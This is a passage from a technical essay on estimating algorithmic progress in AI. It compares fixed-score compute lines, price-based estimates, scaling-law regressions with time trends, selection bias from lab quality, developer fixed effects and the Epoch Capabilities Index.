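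The longer lines deserve more trust. The three that span more than two years give 16×, 11× and 8.6× a year. The line at 5 is probably too steep, because it starts with GPT-4, which scored 21.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed 5 with a score of 8.3, but it is missing from the dataset because it has no compute estimate. GPT-4 may have been the first model to pass 15, and it was probably the first to pass 20. The line at 20 also has the most record-setters. Its 8.6× is close to the central estimate of 10× that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* got from the same kind of direct comparison, though Epoch AI gives the range of those results as 2× to 400×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. His critic's forecast for one particular score implied about 13×. The data fit a rate of around 10× a year at least as well as they fit 60×.

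Even that figure leaves out inference compute, since Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort. As a check on his trend, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's questions, and by his estimate the cost of running them rose about elevenfold, from $3.40 to about $38. Scher doesn't think this matters much for his purpose, which is to know who could obtain a dangerous capability, because the absolute cost of running a model on one task is usually small. It matters a good deal for estimating a task's total cost.

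### What prices add

Prices offer a way round undisclosed training compute, because anyone can look them up. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

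The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log price after adjusting for the score. The largest sample was for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

To estimate algorithmic progress from prices, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host these models compete with one another, so their prices should stay near the cost of the hardware. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight prices fell 4.6× a year. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices left an estimated algorithmic gain of 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×.

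Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in that division. They treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But according to its title, the source they cite found that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. The corrected figure would be about 3.5×, well inside the interval.

The choice of models makes a far larger difference. The 3.22× covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With all the open-weight models included, the adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85×, with an interval from 0.43× to 1.70×, which is consistent with no progress. Gundlach and colleagues reply that real developers also aim at speed and other abilities, and that a buyer would choose from the best models anyway. That is a fair reason to follow the cheapest models, as step 3 of the procedure also does. But the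 filter removes the later models that would lower the estimated rate.

The single rate also covers a wide spread. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped all models by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31× a year in the highest group and 1.7× in the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nonetheless gives the 3.22× half the weight in its pooled rate of fixed-task efficiency. It also treats the closeness of the 3.22× to the pretraining rate as agreement between two kinds of measurement, although the interval is so wide that the two could hardly have disagreed.

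A later estimate from Epoch AI is much higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, with declines of 7–10× a year on the games and 16–19× in mathematics. In their most striking example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI o3 model in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. That is a fall of more than 80× a year, far faster than is typical in their data.

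None of this is a fall in compute yet. What a user pays for a task is roughly a product of three things:

price = operations used × hardware cost per operation × markup

Only the first of these is compute. Dividing 13× by 1.3 for cheaper hardware leaves 10×. The markup is harder to remove, but data from Gundlach and colleagues offer a rough guide. Prices fell faster when the data included closed models, which have less direct competition. The yearly factor by which prices fell was about 1.15 times as large with closed models as without them on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as large on a set of competition mathematics problems. Dividing the remaining 10× by those ratios would leave between 4× and 9× a year. The ratios come from an earlier period and other models, so this range is only illustrative.

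The hardware correction may also be too small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. How well a chip runs a model depends on its memory and its connections to other chips, as well as its arithmetic. An analyst who corrects only for cheaper arithmetic will credit the other hardware improvements to algorithms.

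There is also no single price trend to correct. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year. At constant measured quality, they fell by 0.73 log points, or about 2.1× a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the fall in price per token ranged from 9× to 900× a year, depending on the score. Part of the difference is that Zhu's index covers a whole market, while Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

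Even a perfect correction would give the compute used to run a model, which can change differently from the compute used to train it. A developer can lower the price by training a small model for longer, since a small model costs less to run, but this raises the training compute. Hernandez and Brown found that training and inference efficiency improved at similar rates in image classification, where a 2017 design matched AlexNet with 18 times less inference compute.

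### Short lines, targeted tests and new scores

Annual rates calculated from short periods can be absurd. If compute falls by a factor r over m months, the annual rate is r^(12/m), so when m is small, an ordinary difference between two companies looks like an enormous trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this implies a reduction of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. The same fivefold difference spread over seven years would be 1.26× a year. Scher's lines above 50 are each based on only two models, released between five and eight weeks apart, so their modest slopes are no more informative than the 30,000× figure.

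Developers also train for the tests. A later model that has practiced on questions like those in a benchmark can reach an old score with less compute without being as good as the earlier model at other tasks. Epoch AI's newsletter essay argues that this should lower estimates only a little, because models do generalize to some extent. Zhu's audit suggests that the effect on a trend can be large even when the effect on rankings is small. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination, where test questions may have leaked into training data, barely changed the ranking of models but moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the 0.73.

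The scores that only recent models reach are of most interest but have the least history. The cost of reaching them also seems to fall fastest. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell at 75× a year when a score was new and at 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. Hernandez and Brown had described a similar pattern in training, where a new capability tends to take a great deal of compute at first and refinement then greatly reduces the compute needed. The 31× that Gundlach and colleagues found for high scores may reflect the same pattern, since high scores are mostly recent. Treating the rate from a score's first year as lasting will overstate how fast costs fall over the long run.

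Some costs don't fall at a steady rate. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's cost figures for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A straight line fitted to those figures would give a rate that matches neither period.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

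Despite these faults, the procedure keeps most new abilities out of the estimate. Each line starts with the first model to reach a given score, so the estimate leaves out anything that model could do that its predecessors couldn't. AlexNet's advance over earlier models, for example, contributes nothing to the 44×. Every later model on the line reaches a score that an earlier model had already reached. Both models were actually trained, so the ratio of their compute doesn't depend on a hypothetical training run.

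Fixing the score does less to keep new abilities out of the measurement when the score is an average over different tasks. The Artificial Analysis index includes tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps, and Scher notes that hardly anyone was training models for that two years earlier. A newer model can reach a score of 20 by being good at tool use, whereas GPT-4 reached it through general knowledge. Some of the measured saving in compute then reflects a new ability rather than greater efficiency. A single narrow benchmark avoids this problem but is easier to train for.

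The procedure can't supply a rate of algorithmic progress for the most capable models. Scher separates two quantities that people call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls. It matters for how soon smaller developers can build what only the largest could build before. Frontier progress is how much improved methods raise the best available performance, for a given growth in compute. It matters for how fast AI would improve if research effort surged while compute stayed the same.

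In the running example, suppose last year's best model took 100 units of compute and a model this year matches its score with 33. Efficiency at that score has tripled. This year's best model used 400 units and scored 10.8 points higher. Last year's methods might have needed 1,200 units to reach that higher score, or might never have reached it. In either case, the least compute used to reach last year's score would be 33 units.

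Catch-up could well be faster than progress at the frontier. Followers can distill a leader's model, they know that the result is possible, and they often learn how the leader did it. But if extra compute improves performance less and less at the frontier, a better method may save more compute there than it does further back. Scher doesn't claim to know how strong that effect is. A catch-up rate of 10× a year is therefore compatible with a much lower rate at the frontier and, in principle, with a higher one. To estimate the frontier rate, an analyst has to estimate how last year's methods would have performed with more compute than they were given, which again requires the fitted curve.

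## Fitting a scaling law and a time trend to many models

With enough models, an analyst can estimate the scaling curve and the efficiency trend together. A regression on hundreds of models estimates how much extra compute helps by comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of compute, and how much better methods help by comparing models from different years that used similar amounts. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a few record-setting models at one score.

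Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, developed the approach on image classifiers. They thought fixed-score estimates depended too much on the choice of score. Older methods could have reached an easy score with a little more compute, so better methods look unimportant, but they might have needed an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard score, so better methods seem to explain nearly everything. They calculated that OpenAI's rate for image classification could vary about tenfold depending on the score chosen. Their own model made accuracy depend on compute and the number of training images, with a yearly improvement in how well classifiers used each. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. In its summary, Epoch AI attributed roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45%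 to better methods and 10% to data.

### The equation

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, covering 2012 to 2023, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The method needs each model's loss on a standard text, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size, and they had all four for 231 of the models. The standard texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank corpus. They left out distilled models because their loss doesn't follow the usual relation to their own size and training data. The study covers only pretraining.

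Their starting point was a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained to test it:

L = E + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from using a finite model and a finite dataset.

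This law describes one fixed set of methods. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues multiplied each input by a productivity term that grows exponentially with the calendar year:

L = E + a ÷ (N × e^(pt))^α + b ÷ (D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly growth, in log points, of the efficiency with which models use parameters and data. If q is 0.69, next year's methods get as much out of a dataset as this year's would get out of one twice the size. Multiplying out the exponents gives the form that they fitted:

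L = E + (a ÷ N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (b ÷ D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

The new coefficients are α_year = α × p and β_year = β × q. The fit yields α, β, α_year and β_year, and the rates of progress follow by division:

p = α_year ÷ α

q = β_year ÷ β

In the formula for q, the numerator measures how fast the data term shrinks each year if the dataset stays the same size. The denominator measures how fast it shrinks as the dataset grows within a single year. Their ratio is the amount of data growth that one year of better methods is worth. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add:

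growth of algorithmic efficiency = α_year ÷ α + β_year ÷ β

The first version of the paper reported α_year = 0.004, α = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The parameter ratio, α_year/α, is 0.06 and the data ratio, β_year/β, is 0.90. They sum to 0.96 log points, or about 2.6× a year. Nearly all of the estimated progress therefore comes from the data ratio, which divides one small number by another. The 95% interval for β ran from 0.023 to 0.062. With β_year held at 0.036, that range would imply data efficiency growth of 1.8× to 4.8× a year.

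Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation. They judged each one by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting its loss. The variant they preferred has separate constants a and b for each benchmark and drops E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. It explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

Dropping E removes the lower limit on loss. The fit then implies that the methods of 2012 could reach any loss, however low, with enough compute, so it assigns a finite efficiency gain even to losses those methods could never have reached.

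### Halving every eight months, give or take

Both versions of the paper report that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or 2.8× a year. The interval in the abstract changed from 5–14 months in the preprint to 2–22 months in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The change looks larger than it was, because the first interval is a 95% interval for the preferred equation and the second is a 90% interval for many equations pooled together. Ho and colleagues give the like-for-like figures in an appendix:

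| Halving time in months | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5–14.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
| Pooled equations, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled equations, 95% interval | 1.5–17.6 | 0.9–24.6 |

The medians fell partly because Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors. The pooled interval also widened because they had first pooled the ten best-fitting variants, several of which shared a structure, and later pooled the best variant of each structure. The later pool better represents how much the estimates differ between structures.

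A halving time of 22 months means efficiency grows 1.5× a year, and one of 2 months means it grows 64×. Ho and colleagues say they are skeptical of the faster estimate and report it for transparency, but the slower one is harder to dismiss.

Smaller choices also affect the estimate. Many older models made dozens or even hundreds of passes over the same text, so D could mean either the size of the dataset or the total number of tokens processed. Ho and colleagues used the size of the dataset. If they use tokens processed instead, the median halving time drops from 6.1 months to 3.0. If they also assume a single pass wherever a paper doesn't report the number of passes, the median drops to 1.7 months, and the interval becomes so wide that it no longer excludes zero progress.

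Changes in how people tested models could also be mistaken for better methods. One year of estimated progress lowers perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from loss, by about 10%. Changing how a model splits words into tokens once lowered it by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged network. Models also began to read longer stretches of text at a time, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from this was 10–60% of the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Around an eighth of the models had trained on the test text, but leaving them out hardly changed the estimate, since the halving time for models that had trained only on the benchmarks' training text was 5.7 months.

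The exponential trend is an average over a decade in which progress was probably uneven, with the switch to the Transformer as one large step. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, it implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues point out that they observed no gain of even 10,000× in their data. Few researchers in 2014 trained language models with much compute, so there was little to compare the later models with.

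### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which accounts for 13.8 of the 23.8 log points of growth in effective compute, or 58%. The fall in loss is harder to divide between compute and methods, because how much better methods lower the loss depends on how much compute has already grown.

Suppose that loss, leaving out any irreducible part, is 1 ÷ √(effective compute), and that compute grows 4× while better methods raise efficiency 3×, as in the running example. The loss falls from 1 to 0.289. If an analyst adds the compute first, compute lowers the loss by 0.5 and better methods lower it by another 0.211, so methods get 30% of the credit. Adding the methods first gives them 59%. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which here gives methods 45% and compute 55%.

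Ho and colleagues used their fitted equation to estimate what drove the improvement between pairs of well-known models. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, larger models accounted for 50% of the improvement, more data for 26% and more efficient use of data for 24%. Between a Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, efficiency accounted for only 7%. Overall, they credit 60–95% of the gains to scale and 5–40% to better methods.

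Methods can be improving quickly even when their share is small. Developers were increasing compute very fast in the later period, which Ho and colleagues consider the most likely reason for the decline in share, since they found no sign that efficiency growth had slowed. The shares are also calculated from the same coefficients as the halving time, so they aren't an independent check on it.

### Labs that know how good their methods are

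Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute and methods improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. This widens the interval, but more data would narrow it. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the time-horizon estimate, raised a different problem that more data would not solve.

The equation treats every lab in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic's methods in 2025 were no better than xAI's, and xAI's no better than a university's. If labs differ, they probably learn something about the quality of their own methods from small experiments before they decide how much compute to use. Compute is then correlated with a quality that the analyst can't observe, which causes selection bias in the estimate.

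The direction of the bias is easiest to derive with one input. Suppose the model is so large that only data limits it, and ignore the irreducible loss. Let ε be the log-point advantage of a lab's methods over the trend for that date. Then the true relation is:

ln L = ln b − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

The analyst can't observe ε and fits the equation without it. Two more quantities determine what happens. One is k, the yearly growth of ln D in the dataset. The other is s, which measures how ε varies with data use. If labs that use one log point more data than is usual for the date have methods 0.2 log points better on average, s is 0.2. In a large sample, the fitted coefficients approach:

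fitted β = β × (1 + s)

fitted β_year = β_year − β × k × s

Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives the estimated rate of progress:

estimated q = (q + k) ÷ (1 + s) − k

When s is zero, the estimate is correct. When s is positive, the estimate is too low, and when s is negative, it is too high. (Whitfill assumes that s is above −1, since otherwise more data would appear not to help at all.)

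The sum q + k is the true growth of effective data. An error in the slope scales this whole sum up or down, so the error in the residual is larger when the input has grown quickly.

Suppose the labs with the best methods also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overstates how much of the progress over the years came from growth in data and understates how much came from better methods. The bias reverses if labs with weaker methods compensate by using more data. The regression then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the progress to better methods.

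Whitfill thinks either case is possible. Companies with large datasets tend to have strong engineering teams, which suggests a positive correlation. But the correlation could also be negative, because a company that already leads with a modest amount of data has less reason to use more, while a rival with worse methods has to.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set true progress at 45% a year (strictly, 0.45 log points), gave labs random differences in quality, and varied the correlation between quality and dataset size. The regression's estimate of progress was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The size of the bias depends heavily on how much he assumed labs differ, and he warns against taking these figures too seriously.

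### Is the estimate nine times too high?

Whitfill also offers some evidence about the direction of the real bias. In experiments, researchers hold the methods fixed and choose how much data to use, so quality can't influence the choice. He gives the data exponent from such experiments as about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. A slope that is far too low would suggest negative selection. Since the rate of progress is β_year ÷ β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would make the rate about nine times smaller. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

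The ninefold figure is uncertain because each exponent has two estimates. The 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a chart and fitted the law again. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit had given 0.285, but one of them later confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The published version of Ho and colleagues' paper lowered its data exponent from 0.040 to 0.030. Depending on which estimates one compares, the ratio ranges from 7 to 12.

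The larger problem is that the ninefold correction changes only β. By Whitfill's derivation, selection strong enough to push β down to a ninth of its true value would also have pushed β_year up. With both corrections, the formula gives negative true progress if datasets grew more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, and Whitfill's simulation results imply a rate of roughly one log point a year. At that rate, the corrected estimate implies that data efficiency halved every year. No one believes that language-model methods got steadily worse from 2012 to 2023, so selection can't be the main reason for the low exponent, at least in this one-input version.

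Ho and colleagues have a different explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In that range, the Chinchilla curve has nearly the same slope as an earlier scaling law with a much smaller exponent, so the two laws are hard to distinguish with their data.

The omission of irreducible loss from Ho and colleagues' equation probably matters as well. They fitted the total loss, whereas the experimental exponent describes only the part that more data can remove. On the curve that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the irreducible loss, E, is about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, 1% more data then lowers the total loss by only about 0.06%. That is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.06, which is much closer to 0.04 than to 0.37. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding E to their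 equation barely changed the exponents. But that fit put E at zero for one Wikipedia benchmark and slightly below zero for the other, which is impossible for real text, so the check is very weak evidence against the explanation.

If the exponent is low because the fit leaves out the floor E, the estimated rate of progress may still be roughly right. Leaving out E shrinks β_year and β by about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. A low exponent is therefore weak evidence that the rate is greatly overstated. Whitfill's result about the sign of the bias still stands, as does his point that it applies to almost any estimate from models that labs chose to build.

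Errors in the compute or data figures have a similar effect to negative selection. Overstating a model's compute makes it look larger and less efficient than it is, and understating it does the reverse. Random errors partly cancel in an average growth rate, but in a regression they flatten the slope and so inflate the estimate of progress.

### A separate efficiency for each developer

The simplest response to Whitfill is to stop assuming that all developers are equally good. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fitted:

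logit(score) = constant + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect represents progress that all developers share. It has one value for each of three spans of nine months to a year. The developer effect is a fixed advantage or disadvantage for each of ten major developers and for three groups of other developers. The model effect is whatever remains.

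Dividing any of these effects by β_c turns it into a multiple of compute, as Ho and colleagues do when they divide β_year by β. A tenfold increase in compute raised the logit by 0.789, and the effect of the last period relative to the first was 0.692. The shared gain is therefore 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the first and last periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is about 3.5× a year.

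The spread among developers was much larger than the 7.5× that they all gained together. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times as efficiently, with a maximum of 61×. Whitfill was therefore right to doubt that labs are alike. Even among models from the same developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

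Mertens and colleagues include teacher models and high-quality datasets among a developer's possible advantages, so some of what they call "secret sauce" is the uncounted compute used to train those teachers and produce those datasets.

The developer effects also help explain the fixed-score lines. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell fiftyfold, from a Google model to an Nvidia model. About half of that fall came from shared progress and half from Nvidia's advantage over Google, but a line through the record-setters would count all of it as progress over time.

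At the top of the score range, by contrast, compute is the largest source of gains. Estimated compute grew nearly 5,000× between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by itself predicts a larger gain in score than occurred. The regression can fit the actual score only if GPT-4.5 is inefficient for an OpenAI model. Alternatively, the compute figure for GPT-4.5, an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, may be too high. An estimate ten times too high would account for more than half of the model's apparent inefficiency. When Mertens and colleagues left out all figures from that website, compute was still the largest source of gains among the top models.

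The shared gain is less stable than the single figure suggests. Most of the models come from small developers, and the results differ when the regression covers only the major ones:

| Sample | Models | Effect of 10× compute | Effect of last period | Implied shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
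| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

The last column applies the same conversion to each row. The period effects in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 51× is largely due to a low compute slope. In the full sample, the effect of the middle period was 0.702, slightly above that of the last, so the fit places all of the shared progress by the middle period. The shared gain also depends on the choice of test, and was 11× on a set of hard mathematics problems.

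The study partly answers Whitfill. Developer effects remove any bias from lasting differences between the major developers. They don't help if a developer's advantage changes over time, or if the developer gives more compute to the designs that did best in its early experiments. The 41× spread within developers is wide enough that either could matter. Of the 809 models, 687 come from developers outside the major group and share only three group effects, so the differences among those developers remain hidden in the way Whitfill described.

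The study suggests that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. This pattern would make progress look too fast if an analyst ignored differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone could drop the developer effects and see how much the compute slope changes.

### Ways around selection

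Whitfill recommends experiments. Training the same design at several sizes isolates the effect of size, and training old and new designs with the same compute isolates the effect of design. Most researchers can't afford to run these experiments near the frontier, and results from small models may not carry over. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only about 7.9× in experiments with very small models, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. The difference could come from selection or from scale.

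Families of released models are a cheaper substitute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker took their compute slope from two such families, which avoids most of the selection between labs.

Another option is to use an instrument, a variable that changes how much compute a lab uses without affecting the quality of its methods. The analyst then uses only the variation in compute that the instrument explains. Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument but doesn't name a candidate. A delayed chip shipment might work for a single training run. Export controls are more doubtful, because a lab that can't buy chips has a strong reason to find methods that need fewer. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because compute was growing. If so, a lasting change in compute eventually changes the methods too, and only brief shocks would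 make good instruments.

Analysts can add developer effects without running new experiments. A stricter version, with a separate effect for each developer in each period, would also account for advantages that change over time, because the compute slope would then depend only on comparisons between models from the same developer and period. This requires several models of different sizes from each developer in each period, which few developers except the largest have released. The same remedies apply to regressions on a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, because those regressions also need a compute slope.

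An analyst who can do none of this can still calculate how sensitive the estimate is to selection. Ho and colleagues' pooled halving time of 7.5 months is 1.11 log points a year, and they take compute growth to be 1.39, so effective compute grows by 2.50 log points a year. If the fitted slope were 20% below the true one, the one-input formula, applied to compute, would put the real growth in effective compute at 2.00. Subtracting 1.39 leaves 0.61, which means algorithmic efficiency grew 1.8× a year instead of 3×. If the slope were 20% too high, the figure would be 5× a year. If it were 44% too low, growth in compute would account for all of the progress.

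## Using a general capability score, and how new abilities become efficiency gains

A regression over several years of models needs a measure of performance that works for all of them, and single benchmarks saturate too quickly. Recent models get nearly everything right on the tests people once used for GPT-2, while GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number calculated from its scores on many benchmarks. The index currently uses 41.

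With such an index, an analyst can calculate a residual for general-purpose models over a long period. But the index rises both when models do old tasks better and when they do tasks no earlier model could do, and the calculation converts both gains into compute saved.

### How the index puts benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It treats the score of model m on benchmark b as:

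score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly, as Epoch AI points out, because a small gain in capability takes models from low scores to high ones.

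Running the same models on several benchmarks makes the benchmarks comparable. Suppose a model scores 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another, and both benchmarks have a steepness of 2. The model's capability is then half a unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and half a unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is one unit harder. We can then use one scale to compare a weak model tested only on the first benchmark with a strong model tested only on the second.

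The Rosetta Stone team fitted the equation by least squares to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the team fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI's public index uses larger numbers. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

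An efficiency estimate depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and those distances depend partly on the choice of curve. When the team replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about equally good. It is therefore unclear from the data which curve is right, though changing the curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

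### From the index to a rate of efficiency gain

To extract efficiency from the index, the team assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln T + b

Here k is the number of units a model gains when its developer multiplies compute by e, or about 2.7. Everything else that makes one model better than another goes into b. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same, then:

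growth of A = Δb ÷ k

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers some theoretical support for the straight line. It considers a question that a model answers correctly only if it gets every token right. If loss follows a power law in compute, the logarithm of the model's error rate falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, and halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. The benchmark score levels off near 100% while the underlying capability scale keeps rising. But the argument treats tokens as independent, ignores irreducible loss, and concerns tasks that the method can eventually master.

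To estimate k, the Rosetta Stone team used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since the four models in each generation share a training recipe and differ in compute. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, and 0.297 ÷ 0.168 gives 1.77 log points, or about 6× a year. The team also tried several other methods:

| How the slope k is estimated | Models the trend follows | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
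|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA families | Most capable | 6× | 1–50× |
| LLaMA families | Most efficient (highest b) | 9× | 3–40× |
| All models together, ignoring dates | Most capable | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| All models together, ignoring dates | Most efficient | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| Regression on compute and date | All | 20× | 7–40× |
| No slope: compute compared at similar index values | Record-setters | 10× | 2–400× |

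The ranges in the third, fourth and fifth rows are 95% intervals. The other ranges show the spread of results across model families or capability levels.

Most of the disagreement comes from the slope, k. It is 0.20 for the LLaMA 2 family, which implies 4× a year, and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which implies 20×. The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

The slope for all models together is 0.22, which is probably too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a fit that ignores dates attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. The narrow interval around 3.5× doesn't account for this bias. The results of the regression, which includes dates, imply a slope of about 0.12. But compute and dates rose together, so the regression can't separate their effects well, and it is subject to the selection bias that Whitfill described.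 A reader who trusts neither fit has only the LLaMA families, with a range from no progress to 50× a year.

The team also checked whether developers' attention to particular tests had inflated the index. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that leading labs report than on those they don't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A difference of 0.12 is about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Dividing it by 0.168 converts it to a factor of two in compute, so even a modest distortion of the index can matter for efficiency estimates.

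### The 2026 revision of the index

Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates that also allows direct comparisons between models. The rates in the table predate this version. Combining the new scores with the old k of 0.168 would mix two scales, so k has to be estimated again.

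*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, November 2026) points out a weakness in how the new version treats perfect scores. The logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so a statistical model that works with logits has to replace a perfect score with something slightly lower. For a benchmark with a steepness of 1, using 99% places the AI model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and using 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. The difference of 2.3 units is about four years of frontier progress on the original scale. An AI model's other scores would offset much of this difference, but the newest models get most of the perfect scores, and those models determine the recent trend.

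### The same split for time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues calculated their figure of 3.5× a year the same way, but used the logarithm of the time horizon instead of C and their slope γ, about 0.45, instead of k. The time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

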